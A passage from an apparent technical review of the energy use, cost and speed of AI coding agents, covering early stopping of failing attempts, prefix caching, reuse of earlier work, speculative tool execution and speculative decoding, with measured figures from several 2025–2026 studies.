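Most of the difference comes from the model and the hardware. The laptop's model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, and Pham and colleagues stored them in 4 bits, so it reads about 1.5 gigabytes per token, compared with 54 gigabytes for the server's model. It also ran without reasoning and wrote about 7,400 tokens per attempt, while the server's agent wrote about 51,000. The laptop's processors drew about 20 watts for 8 minutes, compared with 1,406 watts for 35 minutes on the server. Pham and colleagues counted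 only the CPU and GPU, but this matters less because leaving out everything else would lower the server's figure by only a fifth.

The laptop agent solved 18.8% of the tasks, so it used 14.4 Wh per solved task, 90% of it on failed attempts. The server agent would have used 57 times as much energy per solved task even if it had solved all 50. But a user whose bug is among the 81% that the laptop agent didn't solve would still need more attempts or a better model.

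#### Stopping an attempt that is likely to fail

To reduce the energy wasted on failed attempts, Pham and colleagues trained a small classifier, AgentStop, to predict from the first few steps whether an attempt will succeed. It uses the ten tokens the model gave the lowest probability in each step, the length of each step's output and how much each step repeats the one before. It runs once, after a chosen step, and consumes almost no energy. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, it rates the first as more likely to succeed about 60–70% of the time.

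Using the classifier after the fifth step cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. Wasted energy includes the energy used by attempts that would have succeeded if the classifier had not stopped them. If the same percentages applied to all 500 attempts in full, the energy per solved task would fall by about 13%, from 14.4 to 12.6 Wh. Pham and colleagues calculated the savings from recorded attempts, without rerunning the agent.

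A fixed limit of 60 steps would also have saved energy without losing any successes, because the harness allowed 100 steps but no attempt succeeded after step 60. Pham and colleagues left out the energy used after step 60 when they calculated AgentStop's savings.

### Output tokens use most of the energy

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, estimated how much energy each kind of token uses. They recorded the GPU energy of several hundred thousand model calls on SWE-bench Verified tasks, subtracted idle power and fitted this equation:

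energy of a call = a + b₁ × new input tokens + b₂ × cached input tokens + b₃ × output tokens

Here a is a fixed amount of energy per call. The table gives the other coefficients in millijoules per token. The A100 and B200 are NVIDIA GPUs, and the B200 is the newer one. The first model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token.

| Model and GPU | New input | Cached input | Output |
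|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on A100 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 967 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on B200 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 660 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on B200 | 34.0 | 2.0 | 3,512 |

The equation accounts for about 98% to 99% of the variation in energy between calls. An output token uses roughly 30 to 100 times as much energy as a new input token, and 700 to 1,700 times as much as a cached one. Large batches would probably narrow the gap by lowering the energy of each output token.

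Price is a poor guide to energy use. At list prices, output made up about 8% of the cost of the median Claude step in the logs of daily use. If Claude had the same energy coefficients as Qwen3.6-27B, output would account for about 76% of the energy used in that step. Claude's coefficients are unknown, but they would have to be very different from Qwen's for output's share of energy to match its share of cost.

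The total number of tokens is no better a guide to energy use. With Qwen3.6-27B, a single agent processed an average of 2.71 million tokens per task and used 57 kJ. HyperAgent, a system in which one agent directs three others, processed 1.59 million but used 122 kJ, because it wrote more than twice as much output. Its agents repeatedly looked up the same code and copied it into their reports to one another.

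The single agent's 57 kJ is about a fiftieth of the 2,989 kJ that Luo and colleagues measured with a model of the same size on the same benchmark. Cho and colleagues counted only the GPU's energy above idle, and only during model calls. They also stored the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 and used a faster GPU, and their agent wrote less than a third as many tokens. Figures from different studies can therefore differ widely even when the model and tasks are similar.

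#### Writing less

Cho and colleagues' remedy, Librarian, is a single search agent that retains what it has already read during the task. It returns file names and line numbers, and the harness inserts the corresponding code. Adding it to two multi-agent systems reduced GPU energy per attempt by 11% to 30% with little change in success rates. With HyperAgent and Qwen3.6-27B, energy fell from 122 to 91 kJ, and the success rate went from 69.8% to 72.0%. Just telling HyperAgent's agents to write tersely reduced energy more, to 79 kJ, but the success rate was slightly lower at 68.0%.

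Luo and colleagues suggest that shortening an agent's history could save energy. Cho and colleagues tested a crude version of this, in which each agent kept only its last five tool results. Energy use rose by 11% to 54% in all four combinations of system and model, and success rates fell. Agents had to look up again the information they had lost, and changing the earlier text probably also made some cached results unusable.

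When writing short functions, a model can waste energy by continuing to generate text after the code is complete. Solovyeva and Castor found this in three of the ten small models they tested. Cutting off the unnecessary text saved 44% to 89% of the energy without lowering accuracy.

### Several agents on small tasks

Using several agents also multiplies energy use on small tasks. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared systems of one, two and four agents with a direct request to a model. The tests covered five kinds of task, including writing code, finding security flaws and analysing logs, and mostly used models with 4 to 7 billion weights. On average, the four-agent systems used 6.36 times as much energy as a direct request and took 6.07 times as long.

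On the short Python exercises in HumanEval, the direct request had the highest average success rate, 96.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. The differences between the designs were not statistically significant. None of the four roles in the coding system involved running the program, so the result also provides little evidence about agents that test and revise their code. Four agents did best at finding security flaws, with an average score of 55.4 against 49.7 for a direct request, but that difference was not significant either.

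Astekin and colleagues estimated the energy used by the experiment's own process rather than by the whole machine. One of their servers had eight large GPUs, and this method aims to exclude their idle power. The method is reasonable for comparing designs, but it understates the server's total energy use.

### When energy and time diverge

Energy and time were almost perfectly correlated in that study (r = 0.987 on logarithmic scales), and Astekin and colleagues conclude that optimizing one effectively optimizes the other. This is a fair description of agents that take turns on one machine at nearly constant power, but it does not hold when work runs in parallel. Suppose five attempts take 4 minutes each on a machine that draws 1.4 kilowatts, and running them as a batch hardly slows them down.

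| Arrangement | Wait | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| One after another on one machine | 20 minutes | 0.47 kWh |
| At the same time on five machines | 4 minutes | 0.47 kWh |
| At the same time on one machine, as a batch | just over 4 minutes | just over 0.09 kWh |

Splitting the work across five machines cuts the wait by 80% but saves no energy, while batching reduces both the wait and the energy use. Similarly, in the earlier timing example, cancelling attempts shortened the wait without reducing machine time.

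Limiting a GPU's power can also affect energy use and speed differently. When Luo and colleagues limited each GPU to 400 watts, the model worked through the mathematics problems as fast as before at lower power, because memory was what limited its speed. At 300 watts, it ran at a third of the speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. For chat at four requests per second, however, the 300-watt limit gave the lowest energy per token, though it reduced speed.

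#### Adjusting the number of samples to the load

Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *ATEST*, use the state of the GPU to decide how many answers a model generates before taking a vote. Their system starts with one answer and can generate up to eight. After each round, it estimates how much more certain the vote would become with further answers, predicts from recent measurements how much energy those answers would use, and stops if the gain per joule is too small. They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not code.

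Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured 122 joules when an otherwise idle GPU generated four answers to a mathematics question, and 456 joules when the GPU was busy with other jobs. They counted all the energy the GPU used while answering each question, including energy for unrelated calculations that could not be batched with it. Generating fewer answers on a busy GPU therefore saves less energy overall than their figures suggest. Luo and colleagues found that a busy server used less energy per token, but they divided the energy among all the requests, which the server could process as a batch.

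As the load rose from idle to high, the system reduced the average number of answers it generated per mathematics question from 2.09 to 1.00, and accuracy was 60.0% at both levels. Over the whole test, it answered 62.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.4% for a method that always generated four answers. Most of that gap arose because the fixed method ran short of its energy allowance and refused 51.8% of the questions, which counted as wrong. Without competing jobs, generating four answers per question used the least energy per correct answer on three of the four question sets.

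Deciding after each round whether to generate more answers also made some users wait longer. On the mathematics questions, the slowest 5% took at least 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for a version that chose the number of answers in advance and generated them all together. But the adaptive version used slightly less energy per correct answer.

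## Tests of caching and other reuse of earlier work

Coding agents repeat much of their work. They send the same history to the model at every step, open the same files in every attempt at a task, and work out how to run a project's tests each time they start on a new bug. A prefix cache lets the server skip processing the repeated history. It doesn't change the model's input, so it should not affect the quality of the code. Systems can also reuse parts of earlier attempts, notes from earlier tasks, tool results or whole answers, but each of these can introduce errors.

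### How a prefix cache works

During prefill, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To generate a new token, the model uses the keys to find the relevant earlier text and the values to draw information from it. A prefix cache keeps these results after the request has ended:

1. The server processes the first request and stores the keys and values, with a record of the text they belong to.
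2. When the next request arrives, the server compares it with the stored text, starting from the first token.
3. It loads the stored results for the part that matches and runs prefill only on the rest.
4. It stores the results for the new part, so that the next request can use them too.

The match has to be exact and start at the beginning, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If a harness puts the current time in the first line of its instructions, a change in the time changes the keys and values for everything after it, even where the text is the same. Adding text at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged. An agent's history normally grows this way, which is why about 96% of the input tokens in the logs of daily use came from the cache.

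Cache entries expire because they take up a lot of memory. A model with 60 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, would need about 246 kilobytes per token, or about 25 gigabytes for a history of 100,000 tokens. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers keep entries for between 5 minutes and 24 hours, and that the minimum prompt length for caching ranges from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

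Providers bill for the whole history at every step, but charge less for the cached part. The server still has to store and load the cached results, and the chip has to read them again for every new token. According to Lumer and colleagues, cached tokens in January 2026 cost a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half for the older GPT-4o. Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal price for text it added to the cache, and Google charged an hourly storage fee.

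Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found in July that their bills still matched Anthropic's rates of 1.25 times the normal price to write a token to the cache and 0.1 times to read it. At those rates, a token that N later requests reuse costs a total of (1.25 + 0.1 × N) times the normal price. A token in the first request of a 20-step task is reused 19 times, so it costs 3.15 times the normal price.

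### A 20-step example

Suppose that a task takes 20 steps, and that the input grows by 2,000 tokens per step, from 20,000 at the first step to 58,000 at the last. The average input is 39,000 tokens, so the model receives 780,000 in total. Without a cache, the user pays the full price for all of them. With a cache, each token costs the full price only once, which makes 58,000 tokens, and the other 722,000 cost a tenth:

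58,000 + 722,000 / 10 = 130,200

The input therefore costs as much as 130,200 uncached tokens, or 83% less. With Anthropic's charge for storing new text, the saving is 81%.

To compare this with the saving in time, suppose the model writes 500 tokens per step, prefill runs at 10,000 tokens per second and decoding at 50, and input costs $3 per million tokens and output $15.

| | Without cache | With cache | Reduction |
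|---|---|---|---|
| Input cost | $2.34 | $0.39 | 83% |
| Output cost | $0.15 | $0.15 | 0% |
| Total cost | $2.49 | $0.54 | 78% |
| Prefill time | 78 s | 6 s | 93% |
| Decoding time | 200 s | 200 s | 0% |
| Total model time | 278 s | 206 s | 26% |

The cache nearly eliminates prefill but doesn't shorten decoding, which takes most of the time. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens per step and the harness left the extra reasoning out of the history, the cost would still fall by 66%, but the time would fall by only 8%. Any time spent running tools would make the percentage of time saved even smaller.

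If a slow test suite delays step 11 until the cache expires, the server has to process 38,000 tokens again, which takes about 4 seconds and adds 10 cents, a quarter of the task's input cost. If the first line of the prompt changes at every step, the cache never matches. The input then costs the full $2.34, or $2.93 if the provider charges extra for storing text in the cache.

### Measured savings

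Lumer and colleagues tested caching on web research, not on code. Their agents answered difficult questions by searching the web repeatedly, following 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. The researchers inserted random strings into the prompt to prevent matches beyond chosen points, and ran 40 sessions per model and setting. With the best setting for each of four models, cost fell by 41% to 80% and the time to the first token by 6% to 31%. (The paper's abstract gives 13% to 31%, which leaves out Gemini.)

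With GPT-4o, caching the full context made the first token arrive 8.8% later than with no caching, while caching only the instructions made it arrive 30.9% sooner. Lumer and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from storing search results that no later request reuses. This explanation is uncertain, because adding a random string to a prompt prevents a later match but doesn't necessarily stop OpenAI's automatic cache from storing the text. The slowdown could also be noise. In a separate test with 500-token prompts, which are too short to cache, three models were 10% to 18% slower with caching nominally on, which Lumer and colleagues attribute to variation between servers.

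The paper recommends caching only stable text such as the instructions. In its sessions, this saved about as much money as caching everything, because the instructions made up most of the repeated input. But in the 20-step example, caching only the first 20,000 tokens would raise the input cost from $0.39 to $1.31. A coding agent reuses its growing history at every step, so it should usually cache the history too.

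*Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how easily a harness can lose the benefit of caching. In the test, an agent opened a chain of files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and had to report the sum of the numbers. With 60 files and no caching, a run cost $2.03 on average. In one trial, the harness rebuilt the whole history as a single block at every step and marked the end of the block for caching. The server looked for a stored entry ending at that mark, but each block was longer than the last, so it never found one, and the run cost $2.06. With the same amount of text, the charge for storing it would have raised the input cost by a quarter, so this run probably processed less text than the uncached ones.

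When the harness instead sent the history as separate messages and only added new ones at the end, the cost fell to $0.37. But only one of three runs got the right sum, and with 120 files none of ten did. Caching probably didn't cause these failures, since 22 of 30 runs with 120 files also failed when the harness sent the history as a single uncached block. When the agent was told to write itself a note at every step, all 30 runs got the right sum, at $0.97 per run with caching.

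Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested software that replaces the history with a compact summary. Caching lowered its cost by only 11%, from $0.74 to $0.66 with 60 files, because refreshing the summary every five steps changed text that the server had already stored. Refreshing it every 20 steps lowered the cost to $0.55, with no failures in three runs.

Shortening the input doesn't reliably save money. Weinberger and Hozez compared Claude Code with and without software that compresses tool output. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of the tool output, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so removing that much of it could save at most 1.3% of the bill. An agent that misses something in the shortened text may search again or run more tests, and each extra step sends the whole history again. About 75% of the cost came from the harness's instructions and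 tool descriptions. These sessions averaged about ten requests, and that share would be lower on longer tasks.

### Restarting partway through an earlier attempt

Several attempts at the same issue often begin alike, with the agent searching for the relevant code and opening the same files. *SWE-Replay* skips some of this by restarting from a point inside an earlier attempt. The first attempt always starts from scratch, and each later one has an equal chance of starting from scratch or restarting. To restart, the system takes these steps:

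1. It discards earlier attempts whose final patch breaks any of the project's existing tests.
2. It groups the steps of the remaining attempts by which files the agent had already opened, and picks a group at random, favouring groups with few steps.
3. It picks a step from that group at random, favouring steps with many paragraphs of reasoning.
4. It restores the project's files to their state before that step.
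5. The model writes a new step in place of the old one and continues from there.

The system chooses groups and steps at random, weighting a group of v steps by e^(1/v) and a step with l paragraphs of reasoning by e^l. It is therefore about 2.5 times as likely to pick a group of one step as a group of ten, but about 20 times as likely to pick a step with five paragraphs as one with two. The idea is that long reasoning marks a difficult decision, where a different choice might lead to a different patch. On the username bug, the system might restart just after the agent has opened the right file and before it decides to change only the ASCII class.

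The table compares ten attempts from scratch with ten that include restarts (five on SWE-Bench Pro), all in the same simple harness. In both cases the system discarded patches that broke existing tests and chose among the rest by majority vote. Costs are per task and assume that all earlier text stays in the cache.

| Benchmark and model | Solved, from scratch | Solved, with restarts | Cost, from scratch | Cost, with restarts |
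|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 60.2% | $1.52 | $1.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 75.6% | $2.88 | $2.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral Small 2 | 62.2% | 63.2% | $1.53 | $1.36 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Devstral Small 2 | 28.7% | 29.0% | $1.29 | $1.25 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Devstral Small 2 | 31.0% | 38.0% | $1.22 | $1.11 |

The paper's "3.8%" improvement on SWE-bench Verified is relative, equal to 2.2 percentage points. Most of the differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. The largest, on SWE-bench Multilingual, is 21 more tasks solved out of 300. The number of output tokens on SWE-bench Verified fell by 12% to 20%, and energy use would probably fall by a similar share, since generating output tokens uses most of the energy.

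The savings are limited because more than half of the attempts still start from scratch. If there is enough hardware to run ten independent attempts at once, restarting also makes the user wait longer, because a restart can't begin until an earlier attempt has finished. The published algorithm runs all ten attempts one after another.

On a 50-task subset, restarting from random steps without discarding any attempts cost $1.78 per task, compared with $1.73 for starting from scratch. Discarding patches that broke tests lowered the cost to $1.53, which accounted for most of the saving. Adding the rules for choosing a step lowered the cost by only another cent, to $1.52, but raised the number of tasks solved by two.

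A restarted attempt keeps any mistakes made before the restart point. If the agent misread the issue in its first step, all the attempts that branch off later may share the misreading. Discarding patches that fail existing tests won't help if those tests don't cover the faulty case. Several branches of one bad attempt could then outvote a correct patch from an independent attempt. Some evidence suggests that restarts can also help an agent recover from a mistake, since agents with restarts opened a wider range of files. On one task, the agent kept editing the file named in the issue when it started from scratch, but found the fault in another file in a restarted attempt.

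The paper's theoretical argument assumes that restarting from any step of a correct attempt produces another correct patch. Such restarts add votes for the right answer but can't raise coverage, because the task already has a correct patch.

### Notes from earlier tasks

A developer usually works on the same project for months, so an agent could reuse what it learned on earlier tasks. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 Claude Code runs in six repositories. Once an agent had completed five tasks in a repository, 30% of its tool calls repeated an action from an earlier task there. Each request included descriptions of 23 tools, but the agent used at most seven of them in any repository.

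*Helping AI coding agents work smarter, for less* (2026) announces an open-source plugin that adjusts existing agents through their settings. The plugin adds one-line notes to the instructions, such as which command runs the tests, removes tools that the agent hasn't used for three tasks or that a model judges irrelevant, and interrupts attempts that appear stuck. It changes the set of tools only between tasks, because tool descriptions come early in the prompt and removing one during a task would invalidate the prefix cache.

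Notes can become outdated when a project moves its files or changes its test command. The system therefore adds a note to the instructions only after three tasks that edited different files have confirmed it. It then keeps a running score:

score = sum over earlier tasks of 0.8^(age in tasks) × (1 if confirmed, −5 if contradicted)

The most recent task has age 1. A contradiction in that task adds −4 to the score, while confirmations from earlier tasks can add at most 3.2 in total, however many there are. A single new contradiction therefore brings the score below zero and retires the note. But the agent still has to follow the outdated note once before the system can detect the problem.

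Li and colleagues tested the system on 277 SWE-bench tasks, in chronological order within each repository, with five combinations of agent and model. Average cost fell by between 18.4% and 30.9%, including the system's own model calls. The success rate rose slightly in four combinations and fell by 1 percentage point in the fifth. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, cost fell by 23.6% and success rose from 74.7% to 76.0%. Switching the same agent from high to medium reasoning effort saved 26.6% but lowered success to 70.0%.

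Li and colleagues tested each measure separately. Removing tools saved the most, 13.2% with Sonnet 5 and 17.7% with Opus 4.8, while notes saved 11.8% and 14.3%. This fits the billing data from Weinberger and Hozez, in which the harness's fixed text accounted for most of the cost.

The system starts in each repository with no earlier tasks to learn from, so its savings take time to appear. The first tasks cost more than usual in five of the six repositories, but by the sixth task the total cost was lower than usual in all six. Someone who needs only one or two repairs in a project might therefore save nothing. The system can also remove a tool that the next task needs, and it restores the full set only every five tasks.

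### Reusing tool results

A harness could also store the result of a command and return it when the agent runs the same command again. Little direct evidence exists on how much this would save in coding. The 30% repetition rate that Li and colleagues found is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because they counted two commands as the same if their first six words matched, and two readings of a file as the same even if its contents had changed in between.

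The main danger is returning an outdated result. Suppose an agent runs the tests, fixes the username bug and runs them again with the same command. A cache that checks only the command would return the old failure. To be safe, the cache has to compare everything that could affect the result, including the project's files, installed package versions and environment settings. Even when all of these are unchanged, tests that depend on the time, the network or random numbers may give different results, and caching a lucky pass would hide the fact that they sometimes fail.

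Caching file reads and searches would save little time, because a few long calls account for most of the tool time in daily use. These long calls are likely to include many builds, test runs and experiments, whose results can change with every edit. A cache would help most when an agent repeats a slow check without changing anything, like the agent described earlier that reran a passing test suite six times. Even then, it would not save tokens, because the harness would still have to send the result to the model.

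A stored or shortened result also has to work for other programs that use it. Weinberger and Hozez describe a case in which a tool replaced raw search results with a ranked summary. Another command then counted the lines of the summary, and the agent got a wrong number without any error message.

### Reusing whole answers

Returning a stored answer avoids calling the model, so it saves decoding time as well as input costs. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to do this on 10,000 online shopping requests, no two of them identical. The correct answer to each was the name of the item and the maximum price.

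One method returns a stored answer only if the request is identical to an earlier one. Another, GPTCache, returns the stored answer to the most similar earlier request. GenCache, the proposed method, has a language model write a short program that produces the answer from the request. For example, the program might find the words between "buy" and "under" and return them as the item. A second model checks the program's answers on earlier requests, and GenCache stores the program if at least half are correct. The table shows how often each method returned a stored or computed answer, and how many of those answers were wrong.

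| Method | Answered, fixed wording | Wrong | Answered, varied wording | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical requests only | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| GPTCache | 90.9% | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
| GenCache | 97.8% | 2.0% | 83.7% | 7.8% |

GPTCache was always wrong because similar requests were for different items. GenCache also made false matches. Given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", one program returned "it in black" as the item. Answering from the cache took about 0.18 seconds, while calling the model took about 3.5 seconds.

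The savings were smaller when Chakraborty and colleagues added GenCache to agents that already reused answers to identical requests. An agent that diagnoses faults in Microsoft's cloud services took 39.9 seconds per incident instead of 53.5, a reduction of 25%. The abstract's figure of 34% is how much longer the agent took without GenCache. By the paper's counts, total model calls, including those used to write and check the programs, fell by about 18%. In 3 of 298 incidents, a false match led the agent to the wrong troubleshooting guide. A shopping agent became only 3% faster with GenCache.

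These tasks are far more repetitive than most programming. A request to reject usernames that end in a line break closely resembles a request to remove the line break and accept the name, but the correct patches are different. Even an identical request can need a new patch once the surrounding code has changed. A cache of whole patches would therefore have to check the state of the project as well as the request, so it would find few matches outside automated jobs that run repeatedly on the same version.

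An answer cache also removes the benefit of repeated attempts. In the earlier example, five independent ones raise coverage from 30% to 83%, but if the cache returns the first program for the other four attempts, coverage stays at 30%. A prefix cache doesn't cause this problem, because the model still generates each program afresh.

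## Tests of running work in parallel

Even with caching, the model still has to generate every output token and run its commands in order. Parallel work can shorten that sequence. The term covers four techniques, which differ in how they affect waiting time, computation and the result.

| What runs in parallel | Waiting time | Total computation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts at a task | About as long as the slowest attempt | Grows with the number of attempts | Rises if the system picks a correct attempt |
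| Parts of one task, each with its own subagent | Falls if the parts are independent | Usually rises | Can rise or fall |
| Tool calls and model calls | Falls by at most the tools' share | Rises with wrong guesses | Unchanged if the system checks what it reuses |
| Several tokens in one pass of the model | Falls unless the server is busy | Rises with wrong guesses | Essentially unchanged |

Running whole attempts in parallel, as in the earlier five-attempt example, doesn't make any of them faster. The other three techniques are meant to shorten a single attempt.

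### Hiding the time that tools take

Suppose that tools account for a share f of an attempt's running time T. If the system could hide all of the tool time behind other work, (1 − f) × T would remain, so

maximum speedup = T / ((1 − f) × T) = 1 / (1 − f)

The speedup is limited to 1.25 times when tools take 20% of the time and 2 times when they take half, assuming there is enough other work to run alongside them. In the logs of daily use, tools took 59.8% of the response time, which gives a limit of 2.5. But the model was active for only 41.0% of the time, which is too little to overlap with all of the tool time. If the commands still ran one after another, the wait could not fall below 59.8% of its original length, so the real limit would be about 1.7.

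In the simplest kind of overlap, the model requests several tool calls at once and the harness runs them together. Coding offers few chances for this. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) says that only 15% to 25% of tool calls in GAIA and SWE-bench can run alongside the previous call, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from 212 recorded sessions on very long coding tasks. The average session spent 9,315 seconds in tools, and running simultaneous requests in parallel saved 54 seconds. To save much more, a system has to start commands before the model asks for them.

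#### Running likely commands early

TomasuLLM starts commands early in four steps:

1. A small model, fine-tuned on recorded coding sessions, predicts the agent's next command.
2. The system runs that command in a private copy of the project and records which files it reads, looks for and changes.
3. Meanwhile, another model predicts what the command will print, so that the small model can guess the command after it without waiting.
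4. When the agent issues its real command, the system checks that it has already run exactly that command, that the files it read haven't changed, that the recorded output is valid, and that it can still apply the command's changes to the project. If so, it returns the recorded output. Otherwise it discards the copy and runs the command normally.

Suppose the agent has just corrected the ASCII class in the username bug. While the model writes its next step, the system can start running the tests in a copy of the code. If the agent then asks for the tests, some or all of the wait is already over. If it corrects the Unicode class first, the early tests ran on an outdated file, and the system has to run them again.

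The system never predicts edits, because their content depends on what the agent has read. It also doesn't run commands in advance if it can't undo their effects, as with sending data over the network. The agent sees only real outputs, not predicted ones.

Yu and colleagues compared this system with the same agent running its commands in order. The model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Benchmark | Tools' share of time | Limit, 1/(1 − f) | Measured speedup |
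|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 35% | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 28 tasks | 40% | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| SWE-Marathon, 18 long tasks | 24% | 1.32 | 1.27 |

(Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour cap. For these, the researchers compared how long each version took to complete the same number of tool calls.)

According to the paper, the first two speedups reach 85% and 81% of their limits. This measure overstates the result, because a system that saved no time would score 65% and 60%. A speedup of 1.31 removes 24% of the running time, which is about two thirds of the time that tools took, and the share for Terminal-Bench is also about two thirds.

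Several things prevent the rest of the possible gain. Only 42% of the commands the system started early were usable, mostly because the agent asked for something else. Setting up a copy, recording what the command does and checking the result usually takes 1 to 3 seconds, or 8 to 12 if the command needs its own copy of some data. The median tool call on SWE-bench Verified lasts 2.1 seconds, so many calls are too short to be worth starting early. Other commands have to wait for an edit or for a server to restart.

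The gain was larger for tasks that spent a larger share of their time in tools. SWE-Marathon tasks with a tool share below 15% ran 1.07 times as fast on average, and those above 40% ran 1.60 times as fast. The largest speedup was 2.07 times, on a task that went from 118 minutes to 57. Tools alone had taken 87 of the original minutes (74%), which is more than the new total, so some commands probably ran at the same time as one another.

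Both versions solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the margin of error on the difference was 4.3 points. The researchers audited 4,010 decisions about whether to reuse a result and found no case where the system wrongly accepted one. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after a command had read it, and the system detected all of them.

Saving this time requires a lot of extra hardware. The two guessing models used 1,480 seconds of GPU time per task, nearly as much as the 1,640 seconds the agent spent decoding, and CPU time rose by 56%. A provider could instead use that GPU time to serve almost one more user. The technique also saves less when tools take a smaller share of the total time. In the benchmark runs by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, tools took at most 17.7% of the time on coding tasks, which would limit the speedup to about 1.2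 times.

#### Letting the model predict its own tool call

SPORK needs no extra model. When the main model begins to reason, the system starts a second copy of the request and makes it write a tool call immediately. The prefix cache already holds the prompt, so this takes little extra computation. If the model gives the tool's name a probability of at least 0.90, the system runs the call while the main request continues reasoning. The system uses the result only if the main request produces exactly the same call.

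Guessing a tool call earlier lets more of the tool's running time overlap with the model's reasoning, but makes the guess less reliable. On GAIA, Qwen3-32B named the right tool 98.3% of the time at the start of its reasoning, but gave the exact arguments only 7.6% of the time. Its accuracy on arguments rose to 61.0% after four fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end, when there was hardly any time left to save.

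The full system lowered the median time per GAIA question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of questions exceed, fell 18%, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. With reasoning turned off, the system took longer on another benchmark than the model did without it, because the model finished before the early call could help.

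Bai and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the speedup:

speedup = T / (T − α × overlap + overhead)

T is the ordinary time for a step, α is the share of steps with a correct guess, and the overlap is the average time hidden in those steps. In one test on BrowseComp, tools took 36.6% of the time, which limited the possible speedup to 1.58 times. The average tool call lasted 8.9 seconds, but a correct guess hid only 1.03 seconds on average. With 38.8% of guesses correct, the system saved about 0.4 seconds of a 24-second step, before counting the overhead. Most calls were too short to hide much, and the few very long ones continued after the model had finished reasoning.

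The SPORK experiments covered search and database tasks, not programming. A coding agent would probably have the same problem, because a few long calls also account for most of the tool time in the logs of daily use. SPORK runs only read-only tools early, which rules out most builds and test suites. File reads and searches are safe to run early, but they take up little of the tool time.

### Checking several tokens at once

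Most of a coding agent's model time goes to decoding. Speculative decoding shortens that time, which overlapping the tools doesn't do. A fast method drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. The check takes little longer than producing a single token, because it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

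If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, a draft of five tokens yields on average

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ + a⁵

tokens per pass. That is 3.7 tokens when a = 0.8 and 2.0 when a = 0.5. If drafting adds a quarter to the time of each pass, decoding becomes 3.0 or 1.6 times as fast.

The draft can come from a small model or from the existing text. Drafting from existing text means finding an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposing the tokens that followed it. This suits coding agents, which often copy file names and lines of code. In the SPORK experiments, it lowered the median time per GAIA question from 50.5 to 34.7 seconds. Adding SPORK then saved a smaller amount of time.

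The acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities for each token, so quality should not change. But servers often use different low-level routines for the two modes, and small rounding differences can slightly change the text.

#### When the server is busy

Batching and speculative decoding both use computing capacity that the GPU would otherwise leave idle, so as an operator adds requests to a batch, checking drafted tokens starts to slow the other requests. *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that speculative decoding stopped helping at batch sizes between 28 and 64, depending on the model and the GPU.

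At that point a user may be waiting mainly in a queue, which faster decoding doesn't address directly. JS² therefore turns speculative decoding off when the expected batch exceeds the measured break-even size. It also gives priority to the tasks predicted to need the fewest further model calls. If one task needs 2 more minutes and another needs 10, running the short one first gives an average wait of 7 minutes, while the opposite order gives 11 for the same total work.

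In one test with Qwen3-14B, tasks took an average of 82.5 seconds with an existing scheduler. The new order of priority reduced this to 55.1 seconds, and adding the switch for speculative decoding reduced it to 44.5 seconds. Across seven setups, JS² was 1.18 to 2.10 times as fast as the best alternative, and the slowest tasks took about the same time as before or less. The tasks were short, averaging 6.5 steps, and none involved work on repositories. The number of remaining steps may be harder to predict on long repairs.

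#### The same tokens can take different times

Most studies of inference-time scaling plot accuracy against tokens or arithmetic operations. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that the best setting by those measures may not give the shortest wait. For example, eight parallel attempts of 5,000 tokens each use twice as many tokens as a single 20,000-token chain, but can finish in about a quarter of the time.

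One study timed reasoning models on mathematics problems with one or more GPUs. Splitting a 14-billion-weight model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each token used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. Splitting a 1.5-billion-weight model made it slower, probably because the GPUs had to exchange messages for every token. Speculative decoding consistently shortened the wait without adding GPUs.

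### Faster serving tiers

Some providers sell faster generation. *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's service that generates 750 tokens per second, about 14 times the standard speed. Vaughan estimates that a three-turn exchange with a subagent would take under 2 seconds instead of 27.

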